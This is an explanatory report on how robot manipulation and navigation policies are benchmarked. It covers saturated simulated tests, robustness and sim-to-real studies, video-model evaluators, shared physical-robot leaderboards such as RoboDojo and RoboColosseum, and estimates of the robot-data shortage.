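The survey finds that current practice fails all four. LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN account for over 70 percent of the papers with simulated tests, and the leading LIBERO scores are within about two points of each other. For a score of 98 percent over 2,000 trials, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. Differences in software and in which saved version of a model is tested can add to this.

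Nearly all the papers report success rates, but 57.9 percent give no figures for speed, safety or statistical uncertainty. The share of papers with confidence intervals or similar estimates fell from 33 percent in 2023 to 11 percent in 2025. Tests on real robots often have 10 to 20 trials per task, and each laboratory chooses its own objects and rules. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent.

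These are failures of common practice, and individual papers can do better. Strong recent models score only about 40 to 55 percent on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, so it can still show differences between them. But fewer than 30 percent of the papers include harder benchmarks of this kind.

### What a near-perfect LIBERO score means

Grachev and colleagues tested how much of LIBERO a robot can solve by looking up actions from demonstrations. Their program stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, each with the actions that followed. At every decision, it finds the stored moments most similar to the current one and executes a weighted average of their actions. It compares images using an image-recognition network trained only on ordinary photographs, and it has no trained control policy. The program succeeded in 91.7 percent of trials, a higher rate than π0 and SmolVLA,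 two of the nine VLAs they tested.

The lookup program works because the tests start close to the demonstrations. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the distances in LIBERO-Object. In six of the benchmark's ten tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting positions, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. All these positions are within 5 millimetres of the object's position in a demonstration.

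Ide and colleagues then moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and changed nothing else. To make sure the task was still possible, they kept only placements where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75 percent of the time. π0.5 and X-VLA had both scored about 98 percent on the standard test, but at the new placements π0.5 succeeded in 89.5 percent of trials and X-VLA in 22.1 percent. In an earlier test, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), π0.5 scored only 38 percent on the Goal tasks after objects moved, while OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. Ide and colleagues' screening may explain part of the difference, because it removed the hardest placements.

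A model that scores 98 percent on LIBERO may generalise well or hardly at all. Fine-tuning can make generalisation worse without changing the score. In one task, after fine-tuning on scripted demonstrations, π0.5 still succeeded every time from the standard positions, but its success rate at new placements fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's own human demonstrations, the average loss was much smaller, at 6.6 percentage points.

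Scores also depend on settings that papers often mention only in the details. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds of motion, before taking a new observation. When Ide and colleagues cut this to 10 actions, its standard score rose from 85.7 to 98.2 percent, and its success at the new placements rose from 40.2 to 89.5 percent. X-VLA's scores hardly changed. At default settings, X-VLA leads π0.5 by 13 points on the standard test, although it does far worse when objects are moved. The survey's question about comparable procedures concerns physical robots, but it evidently applies to simulation as well.

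Researchers have responded with harder versions of the same tests. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's tasks, with changes to the camera angle, lighting, wording and other features. But 85 percent of its instructions end in leftover settings, such as camera codes. Removing them raised one model's success on the Object tasks from 7.3 to 59.0 percent. Two of the ten models gained a lot, and the other eight changed by at most 8.2 points.

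LIBERO-Plus may also become less informative as developers optimise for it. *Is Success All You Need* (2026) reports that the developers of VLANeXt, which scores 83.9 percent on LIBERO-Plus, tried many designs and kept the recipe that did best on the benchmark.

### World action models against VLAs

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, compared WAMs with VLAs on LIBERO-Plus and their own altered version of RoboTwin. They applied seven types of disturbance, one at a time: moving the outside camera, changing the robot's starting pose, rewording the instruction, altering the lighting, swapping the background textures, adding noise to the images, and putting irrelevant objects on the table.

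The RoboTwin tests covered one WAM (LingBot-VA), two VLAs (π0.5 and X-VLA) and MOTUS, a hybrid that contains a video generator but produces its actions through a vision-language model. On LIBERO-Plus, the WAMs were Cosmos-Policy and GE-Act. VLA-JEPA is a VLA that also learned to predict future scenes from videos of people. The table shows success rates for some of the models and disturbances.

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Robot pose changed | Image noise | Extra objects | All seven types |
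|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoboTwin** | | | | | | |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 92.1% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 80.9% | 87.9% | 74.2% |
| MOTUS (hybrid) | 87.0% | 21.6% | 85.0% | 43.1% | 82.8% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 45.6% | 27.6% | 64.9% | 56.8% | 58.6% |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6% | 23.2% | 65.2% | 49.7% | 34.8% | 53.1% |
| **LIBERO-Plus** | | | | | | |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
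| Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 98.5% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 92.7% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| GE-Act (WAM) | 94.4% | 60.7% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| VLA-JEPA (VLA with prediction) | 97.2% | 64.2% | 67.7% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 98.1% | 23.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% | 71.8% | 71.4% |

WAMs do best when a scene's appearance changes but its geometry doesn't. LingBot-VA led in five of the seven categories on RoboTwin, and under altered lighting it succeeded 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 49.6 percent for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of web video used in the models' earlier training. LingBot-VA did much worse when the camera moved or the robot started in a different pose, and MOTUS beat it by almost 50 points when the starting pose changed.

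Strong VLAs can match WAMs overall, since π0.5 has the highest total on LIBERO-Plus. But π0.5 needed far more varied training, including data from several kinds of robot, web images and spoken instructions, while Cosmos-Policy went straight from general video to fine-tuning on the task. If a shortage of robot data is holding back robot control, skipping that extra training may matter more than a few points of success rate.

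The RoboTwin result is weaker evidence for WAMs than the totals suggest. LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 13.7 points without disturbances and by 15.6 points with them, so very little of its lead comes from greater robustness. It was also the only WAM in that half of the study, and Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves.

The 3.5-point gap between π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy on LIBERO-Plus is too small to show which is better, because a single model's score can vary by much more between evaluations. The older model π0 scored 53.6 percent overall in the benchmark's original paper, 69.4 percent in Zhang and colleagues' rerun with different software, and 42.9 percent in Grachev and colleagues' test on a sample of 420 variants.

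The simulator pauses while a model computes, which also favours the WAMs because they are slower. π0.5 takes 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, and the WAMs take at least 4.8 times as long. LingBot-VA has a faster setting for real robots that takes 480 milliseconds, but its RoboTwin scores come from a setting that takes 5.2 seconds. The success rate doesn't reflect this delay, during which a real robot would have to stand still or act on old information.

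### The gap between simulation and reality

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap. Part of it is visual, because simulated images lack the glare and clutter of real camera images. Part comes from contact and soft materials, which are hard to simulate, and part from control, since a simulated motor may follow a command more exactly than a real one. A policy can therefore perform worse on a real robot than in simulation, though one trained only on real images may perform better.

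A simulator could still be useful if it ranked policies in the right order. SimplerEnv was built for this purpose, and its developers reported that its results correlated strongly with real ones on the two robot set-ups they copied. But according to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, SimplerEnv doesn't support policies that use a wrist camera, and a 2025 study found that it failed to predict the performance of recent general-purpose VLAs. A simulator validated on one generation of models may need to be validated again for the next.

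A newer attempt is X2Real, a set of 44 tasks from a Chinese robot company, described in X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The developers replayed recorded motions of a real arm in the simulator and adjusted the simulated motors until the two arms agreed to within millimetres. They then trained a policy on real demonstrations only, and ran it on eight tasks both in simulation and on the real robot. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.74 for success rate and 0.84 for a progress score that gives partial credit for completed stages. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.)

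Those eight points all come from one policy, so they can't show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly. They show that tasks which are hard in reality tend to be hard in the simulator, but the sample is small, and a conventional 95 percent interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.07 to 0.95.

Similar success rates in simulation and reality can also hide different behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100 percent of real trials and 80 percent of simulated ones, but it needed one attempt to pick up the spoon in reality and typically many in simulation. It placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 percent of real trials and never in simulation. There, a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, a situation the robot had never encountered.

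X2Real separates current models, which LIBERO no longer does. X Square Robot collected the training data in a plain green-screen setting and tested policies both there and in new conditions. In the new conditions, the best policy, the company's own, fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent, and π0.5 fell from 26.1 to 16.1 percent. On three tasks in which a wheeled robot had to fetch something and put it elsewhere, the company's policy fell from 58 to 5 percent when only the background and the table's appearance changed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that control is nearly solved, though a developer's benchmark may favor its own model.

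Partial credit also captures progress that completion rates miss. DreamZero completed under 5 percent of tasks in familiar conditions but earned 34 points out of 100 for progress. Across models, policies often got through the early stages and failed at the precise final step. A robot that gets the plug to the socket but can't insert it has still failed the user, but its developer has a different problem to solve than if it had reached for the wrong object.

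The company also connected GPT-6 Astra to the simulated robot. Astra received camera images and replied with positions for the arms and grippers. It succeeded 36.2 percent of the time in new conditions, slightly more often than the company's specialised policy. It was better at tasks that mainly require reasoning (47 against 36 percent) and worse at those that mainly require skilled movement (25 against 32 percent). This gives some support to Binder's view that general AI will supply the missing control. But each decision took more than 30 seconds, with the simulation paused, and Astra had only ten trials in each environment.

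### Video models as evaluators

Building a simulator by hand takes a lot of work for each new scene, so some researchers use video generators instead. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained one on 381 hours of recordings of a robot clearing a table. The policy proposes actions, the model generates what the cameras would show, and the policy reacts to those images. To catch errors, the model also infers which actions would have produced its images, and the evaluation stops if these differ too much from the policy's actual actions.

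Tseng and colleagues compared seven versions of π0.5 in this imagined world and on the real robot. People who didn't know which videos were real judged whether the robot went for the right object, lifted it and placed it correctly. The correlation between imagined and real success rates was 0.929.

That figure rests on 21 data points, but they come from only seven versions, with three points each, so the test is smaller than it looks. Following the instruction was far easier for every version than placing the object, with average real success rates of 80 and 23 percent. An evaluator that gave all seven versions the same three scores, the real averages for the three criteria, would be useless for choosing between them but would still reach a correlation of about 0.76 on these figures. SC3-Eval clearly does better than that, but the sensible baseline is 0.76 rather than zero. All seven versions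 also share one architecture and worked at one table, in episodes of about 20 seconds.

HF-WM has the most striking result, a correlation of 0.983 between success rates in its generated videos and those in real trials, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six policies from RoboArena, a ranking based on real-robot trials, using 90 matched sessions for each policy. HF-WM generated a video from the opening image and actions of each session, and GPT-5 judged whether the robot had succeeded.

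HF-WM's accuracy probably comes partly from its training, which included deliberately altered actions to teach it to show failures. Video models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to show the robot succeeding whatever it does. The test was easier than SC3-Eval's in another respect, because HF-WM received a complete list of actions and no policy had to respond to its images. The actions alone can largely reveal the outcome, for example when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

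Even a correlation this high is limited evidence when it comes from only six policies. The conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998, and it assumes that the six are a random sample of the policies anyone might want to test. An evaluator can also get a high correlation just by separating weak policies from strong ones. Suppose three weak policies have true success rates of 8, 10 and 12 percent and three strong ones have rates of 58, 60 and 62 percent. An evaluator that reversed the order within each group, scoring them 12, 10, 8 and 62, 60, 58, would still have a correlation of 0.99.

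Tu and colleagues guard against this by reporting how well the rankings agree, and the only discrepancy was a predicted tie between two policies that differed by one success in 90. HF-WM therefore seems able to order these six. But developers more often need to choose between two versions of a policy whose success rates differ by a few points. Even 90 real sessions can't reliably show which is better, because the margin of error at a 50 percent success rate is about 10 points each way. To show that a video model can distinguish such policies, researchers would need to test many more policies with similar success rates, run more real trials of each, and include architectures and tasks that are new to the evaluator.

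## Shared tests on physical robots

Developers check simulators and video models against real trials, but real trials are themselves hard to compare. Two laboratories might each report that a policy puts a cup on a saucer 80 percent of the time, but one may have used a matt cup under steady light and started it near the same spot every time, while the other used a shiny cup beside a window. Their cameras would also sit at slightly different angles, and even new arms of the same model differ a little. Someone has to reset the objects by hand after each trial, and a cup placed three centimetres from its last starting position makes the next trial a slightly different test. Evaluators who know which policy is their own may also be generous in doubtful cases.

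Real trials are also slow, so laboratories run few of them, and chance has a large effect on the results. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tried to learn more from each trial. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and used a statistical model to predict which untried combination would be most informative to test next. Checked against 2,331 real trials on three tasks, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random selection, out of a budget of 100. This helps a laboratory understand its own policy, but comparing results between laboratories requires a shared test.

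### Blind comparisons between two policies

One solution is to let conditions vary from site to site and hold them constant only within a pair of trials. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this at seven academic institutions with the same kind of robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table. An evaluator requests a session, and a central server picks two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes an instruction, runs one policy, puts the objects back and runs the other, then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice. Sunlight and gripper wear still differ between sites, but they affect both policies in a pair about equally.

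Turning these choices into a ranking starts with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each policy has an ability θ and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA))

A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded choices. Leaderboards usually convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

Task difficulty complicates this. Suppose that on one task policy A succeeds half the time and policy B 27 percent of the time. Exactly one of them succeeds in half of the comparisons, and A wins nearly three-quarters of those. On a much harder task, where A succeeds 5 percent of the time and B 2 percent, both robots fail in about 93 percent of the comparisons, and the evaluator has to decide which failure looked better. Atreya and colleagues therefore estimate task difficulty along with ability, which they found ranked policies more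 accurately than the plain model.

To check the accuracy of RoboArena's ranking, evaluators followed each of 612 two-policy comparisons by running the five remaining policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this full set of trials much more closely than a conventional fixed test with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy did. The comparison is biased toward RoboArena, because its ranking and the reference ranking come from the same scenes and evaluators. Still, the result suggests that a few fixed scenes are a poor guide to how a general-purpose policy behaves elsewhere.

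All seven policies were built on two closely related base models, so the study mostly compared ways to output actions. Policies that generated compressed action tokens beat those that used flow matching, at least at following written instructions. Policies that used the simple interval tokens of RT-2 and OpenVLA did worse than either.

Keeping such a test honest is harder than designing it. RoboArena depends on volunteers, who test other people's policies in return for having their own tested. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams did not finish the evaluations they had taken on, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few trials. One marked policy, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place at the time. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026), Pertsch, a maintainer, reported evidence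 that somebody had manipulated the benchmark and said the maintainers had taken steps to protect it. Atreya and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they had not tested the system against dishonest evaluators. Hiding the policies' names may not prevent cheating, since a team might recognise its own policy from the way the arm moves.

### Fixed tasks, and then fixed hardware

The alternative is to test every policy on the same tasks. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a fixed set of tasks on physical robots. Repeating the same tasks gives a success rate, which is more informative than a place in a ranking. But developers can tune a policy to a known list of tasks, as they have with LIBERO.

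*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also standardized the hardware and added a large simulated test. The simulation has 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups. One group repeats familiar jobs in unfamiliar scenes, and another requires precision, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes. Long tasks include sorting several objects into their places. Memory tasks include watching an object disappear on a conveyor belt and later picking out a matching one. The "open" group uses skills from the training data for goals that no demonstration covered. Each task outside the open group came with 100 demonstrations, about 20 hours of data in total.

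Chen and colleagues trained 30 policies, most of them three times from different random starting points, and tested the result of each training run in 50 trials per task. For comparison, three expert teleoperators did the same tasks in virtual reality under the same time limits.

| Group of simulated tasks | Best policy in the group | Its success rate | Expert teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 87.8% |
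| Precision | X-VLA | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | π0.5 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average of the five groups | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.80% | 76.03% |

Several policies that score around 98 percent on LIBERO, including π0.5 and X-VLA, scored below 7 percent here. The experts also failed about a quarter of the time, and more than a third of the time on precision tasks. They completed every task on physical robots, so some of the difficulty may come from the simulator or from working in virtual reality, which would lower the policies' scores a little too.

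Scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues randomised the visuals. Half the trials in the first group used the scene from the demonstrations. The other half changed the background, lighting and target objects, and scattered up to 25 other items around the table. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6 and π0.5's from 20.9 to 5.8. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in three-dimensional structure, fell least, from 21.3 to 7.0. The policies had seen only 100 simple demonstrations with varied visuals, so they had little chance to learn to ignore clutter. A robot that learns a job in one kitchen and moves to another faces a similar change of scene.

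Failed attempts show how policies behave after a mistake. In one task, the robot passes a key from one hand to the other and inserts it in a lock. When the handover failed, many policies carried on with the insertion even though the key was not in position, which is the usual weakness of behavioural cloning.

### RoboDojo on real robots

The physical version has 18 tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots (the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X). A frame holds the arms, cameras and lamps in fixed positions relative to the table. Before each trial, the evaluator sees a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two match. Developers can run their policy on their own computer and control the robot over the internet. Three people score every video without knowing which policy they are watching. The organisers test submitted policies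 on hidden layouts to catch any that were tuned to the known ones.

Ten policies each trained on 100 demonstrations of every task, then attempted each task 10 times, for 180 trials per policy. Expert teleoperators did the same tasks using the same robots. The standings are from 3 July 2026.

| Controller | Success on real robots | Partial-credit score on real robots | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
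| π0.5 | 12.8% | 22.9 | 6.9% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 7.2% | 12.0 | 1.1% |
| G0 | 4.4% | 9.0 | 3.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.9% | 7.9 | 4.2% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 7.6 | 6.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.7% | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| π0 | 1.7% | 5.8 | 1.5% |
| StarVLA-α | 1.7% | 4.1 | 3.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.6% | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| DM0 | 0% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Expert teleoperators | 100% | 100 | 76.0% |

None of the ten policies succeeded at hanging mugs on a rack in 100 combined trials, and none ever plugged in the charger. Nearly half of π0.5's successes came from two easier tasks, stacking bowls and standing up fallen bottles. The list omits newer proprietary models such as π0.7, so it covers policies that outside researchers could train themselves rather than the frontier.

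Rankings in simulation only roughly predicted rankings on real robots, with a correlation of about 0.6 across these ten policies. InternVLA-A1, for example, ranked seventeenth of 30 in simulation but second on real robots. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between RoboLab, its own simulated benchmark, and RoboArena's ratings. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated and physical robots different tasks.

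### What the teleoperators show

The teleoperators' perfect score is the most direct evidence for step 3 of the robotics argument, the claim that control is the missing input. With the same arms, grippers and tasks, success rose from 12.8 to 100 percent when a person took over. The hardware is evidently good enough to cap a pen, pack a backpack or hang a mug, though a better hand might make these tasks easier.

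The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, however. Chen and colleagues trained the policies on teleoperated demonstrations, so the benchmark could only include tasks that people can do through these arms. It doesn't include welding overhead or lifting a patient. The result shows that control is the limit on tasks where the hardware is good enough, but it doesn't show what share of the world's physical work those tasks make up.

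The operators were also unusually good. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice on real robots, about nine months of full-time work, and had helped record the training data. Each policy had roughly one hour of recordings per task, plus whatever its developers had already trained it on. The comparison therefore can't show how well a new operator would do, or whether the policies need a better design or more training.

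Differences in what the operators and policies could see also complicate the comparison. Operators of this kind of rig usually watch the table directly and can lean over to look behind an object, while the policies had one camera on the head and two on the wrists. If the operators had worked from those three camera feeds alone, they might have scored lower, and the sensors would then account for some of the gap. A firm could fix that part by buying more cameras rather than improving its software.

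### How much of the ranking is chance

π0.5 completed 23 of its 180 trials and InternVLA-A1 completed 13. The standard error of a success rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. That gives 2.5 percentage points for π0.5 and 1.9 for InternVLA-A1. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2.5² + 1.9²), or about 3.1 points. The gap itself is 5.6 points, so it is only about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 2 before they call a difference real. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 8 percent of the time.

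This calculation ignores which task each trial belonged to. π0.5 did better on nine tasks and worse on one, and the two policies tied on the other eight. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so π0.5 is probably better. The lower places are much less certain, since G0, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and X-VLA succeeded 8, 7 and 6 times out of 180.

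Chen and colleagues repeated the whole physical test three times for three of the policies, and the standard deviation of the overall success rates was at most 1.3 points. This suggests that the rigs and scoring are consistent. But each repeat used the same trained policy, and the developers trained each policy only once per robot, so the repeats don't measure how much success rates vary between training runs.

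Detecting small differences between policies takes many more trials. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time, a test needs about 390 trials of each. At RoboDojo's pace of 180 trials in 202 minutes, that is about seven hours of robot time per policy. This is feasible for a well-organised test, though it is far more than a single laboratory usually runs.

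### In homes, food courts and factories

The largest shared test so far ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *RoboColosseum* and hired up to 30 full-time operators, so they did not depend on volunteers. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

In the open part, operators at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia and factories in China, invented tasks on the spot and ran 5,699 blind comparisons. The policies had not practiced those tasks. No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any of six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, or using tools. The robots succeeded 30.7 percent of the time on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. Operators recorded the difficulty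 along with the result, so they may have rated some tasks as hard because both robots had just failed them.

In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest estimated rating on two of the robots and GPT-6 Astra on a third, while Grok 4.7 did worse than the VLAs it faced. These results come from real robots in ordinary places, so they are stronger evidence than the earlier simulated test of Astra for Binder's view that general AI will supply the missing control. The evidence is limited because the specialised policies that the general-purpose models matched mostly fail.

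The second part gave each VLA 100 demonstrations per task, recorded on the same robot and at the same site as the test, and then 25 trials per task. The table shows average success over five tasks per robot.

| Policy | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka (research arm) | YAM (two arms) | G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
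| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

π0.5 reaches 84 to 94 percent on two of these robots and 12.8 percent in RoboDojo, although both tests provided 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks account for much of the difference. RoboColosseum's include closing a laptop and putting a mug on a coaster, which π0.5 managed in all 25 trials, while RoboDojo's include hanging mugs, where it never succeeded. RoboDojo also trained one policy per robot for six tasks at once. A success rate is always a fact about a policy and a task together, so "robots succeed 13 percent of the time" and "robots succeed 94 percent of the time" are both accurate reports of the same model.

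The second result is more encouraging for small workshops, because a hundred demonstrations amount to roughly an hour of recording. But a robot that succeeds 93.6 percent of the time still fails about once in 16 attempts, so someone has to stay nearby. Operators also had to stop two tests early for safety, one of them after a single trial.

The humanoid's results are much worse. All five policies scored zero on all five tasks, which included carrying a box, folding a towel and hanging keys, and they met 13 to 23 percent of the criteria for progress. People had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by teleoperating the same robot, so its hardware could apparently do them. Control seems to lag furthest behind hardware when a robot must combine balance, walking and handling objects.

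Nguyen and colleagues also measured how stable their rankings were. Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and subsets of about 4,800 put 95 percent in the same order. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare, much as Liao and colleagues chose their conditions, cut the number of comparisons needed for 90 percent to between 400 and 500. When they split the sites in half at random and ranked the systems separately in each half, the two rankings agreed on about 85 percent of pairs for the Franka and YAM robots but only 59 percent for the SO-101, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

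Rankings also differed between the two kinds of test. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs without practice and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. This is weak evidence for any general rule, because there were only five policies and the tasks differed between the two parts. Still, performance without practice is a poor basis for choosing a policy to fine-tune.

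### VLAs and WAMs on the same tests

In Zhang and colleagues' simulated robustness study, a WAM (LingBot-VA) led on one benchmark and a VLA (π0.5) on the other. Results look worse for WAMs in RoboDojo's simulation, where the four best policies are VLAs. X-WAM comes fifth by partial-credit score and succeeds 3.8 percent of the time, while Fast-WAM succeeds 2.0 percent of the time.

In RoboDojo's randomised scenes, WAMs did not show the advantage they had in the earlier study when only a scene's appearance changed. X-WAM lost 69 percent of its score, about as much as π0.5 (72 percent), and the three other WAMs on the list lost between 88 and 96 percent. RoboDojo's test is harsher, because it changes lighting, background, clutter and target objects together, while Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time. RoboDojo also leaves out LingBot-VA, the strongest WAM in the earlier study. The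 two studies therefore disagree less than the rankings suggest, but they give no reason to expect a WAM to be robust just because it is a WAM.

X-VLA behaved similarly in both. It is very accurate in familiar conditions and came first on RoboDojo's precision tasks, but it lost 83 percent of its score in randomised scenes. π0.5 is the most consistent. It led on LIBERO-Plus, on RoboDojo's real robots and on two of RoboColosseum's four robots. Different groups ran those tests, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single first place.

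Shared physical tests have included almost no WAMs. Nine of RoboDojo's ten real-robot entries are VLAs, and the tenth, InternVLA-A1, is a hybrid that also learns to generate images. RoboColosseum's specialised policies are all VLAs. Claims that WAMs cope better with new places still rest mainly on simulation and on their developers' own trials.

### Finding the way

Most of these tests keep the robot in one place, but a care-home robot also has to get to the kitchen. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that steer by camera alone, on a tracked vehicle and a four-legged robot. A person first drives the robot along the route while it saves pictures at intervals. On later runs, the model compares the current view with the saved pictures, estimates which one is closest, and steers the robot toward the next. Like most manipulation policies,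 the models learned by imitating human operators.

| Model | Type of network | Runs with a collision, 4 m corridor | Runs with a collision, 28 m office loop | Average distance from the goal at the end, snowy car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Simple, fully connected | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 1.1 m |
| ViNT | Transformer | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | Diffusion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 10.8 m |
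| NaviBridger | Diffusion | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | Transformer | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

Guerrier and colleagues conclude that the simplest model matches the newer designs on several measures. They suspect that the training data, around 70 to 80 hours for the two earliest models, has not grown enough to match the networks. There were too few trials to rank the models. Even if two models were equally likely to crash, there would be about a one in ten chance of one crashing in all three trials and the other in none. NoMaD also crashed more often than GNM in the corridor but less often on the office loop.

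The overall failure rate is much clearer. In the office, 17 of 40 runs ended in a collision with an object such as a door frame, desk or chair, even though the models had trained on office data. Guerrier and colleagues think the recordings contain too few near misses and recoveries, a gap that also hurts manipulation policies.

Unlike the tracked vehicle, the four-legged robot had collision avoidance, and its remaining errors were mistakes about its location. In one test it had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left, passing two other open doors. In all five of their runs, NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled that they had arrived when they were on average 8 and 11 metres from the goal, respectively. Conventional navigation avoids some of these errors by building a geometric map with laser sensors, but such maps become unreliable as people move the furniture.

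According to *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (2026), larger pretrained models greatly improve performance when a robot has no training on the site, but they struggle when the information needed for the task is missing from the model's inputs, from what it has learned, and from what the robot has seen so far. The paper's example is a new robot asked to find some shoes in a home it has never seen. The robot can easily recognise shoes, but it has to look in the right room first.

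## Developers' experiments on data and generalisation

A robot could learn where people usually keep their shoes if its training data covered enough homes, but few recordings of robots in homes exist. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens. People wrote most of that text for other reasons, but nobody produces robot recordings as a by-product of daily life, so developers have to pay for every hour of them. Several developers have changed part of the training data and measured how much the robot improved.

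### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known estimate of the shortage. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Text alone gives a similar figure. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, and someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need 114,000 years.

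Goldberg notes that the largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

The calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models, and nobody has shown that they do. A policy built on a vision-language model needs robot data mainly to learn motion. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did chores in homes that were not in its training data. Its training included only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, as well as other robots' data, laboratory recordings and web data.

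The calculation also assumes a constant collection rate, which has become less realistic as developers increasingly record people instead of robots. *RDT2*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, used more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. In November 2026 NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person video with continuous head and hand tracking, part of the million-hour Human-1M collection, according to O'Shei (2026) in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

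The humanoid maker Figure collects faster still. It pays people to film themselves doing chores or their jobs through its Index app. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the app had gathered more than 16 million videos from 108 countries and regions and paid contributors $15 million. Contributors therefore earned a little under a dollar per video on average. Figure later said it was collecting about 35 minutes of new video every second, or 2,100 years of video per year. That would fill Goldberg's gap in 48 years, or in under six if the rate doubled annually. The rate may be a peak, however, since even the 30 minutes a second that Figure gave in August would require nearly an hour a day from each of the app's 44,000 weekly users.

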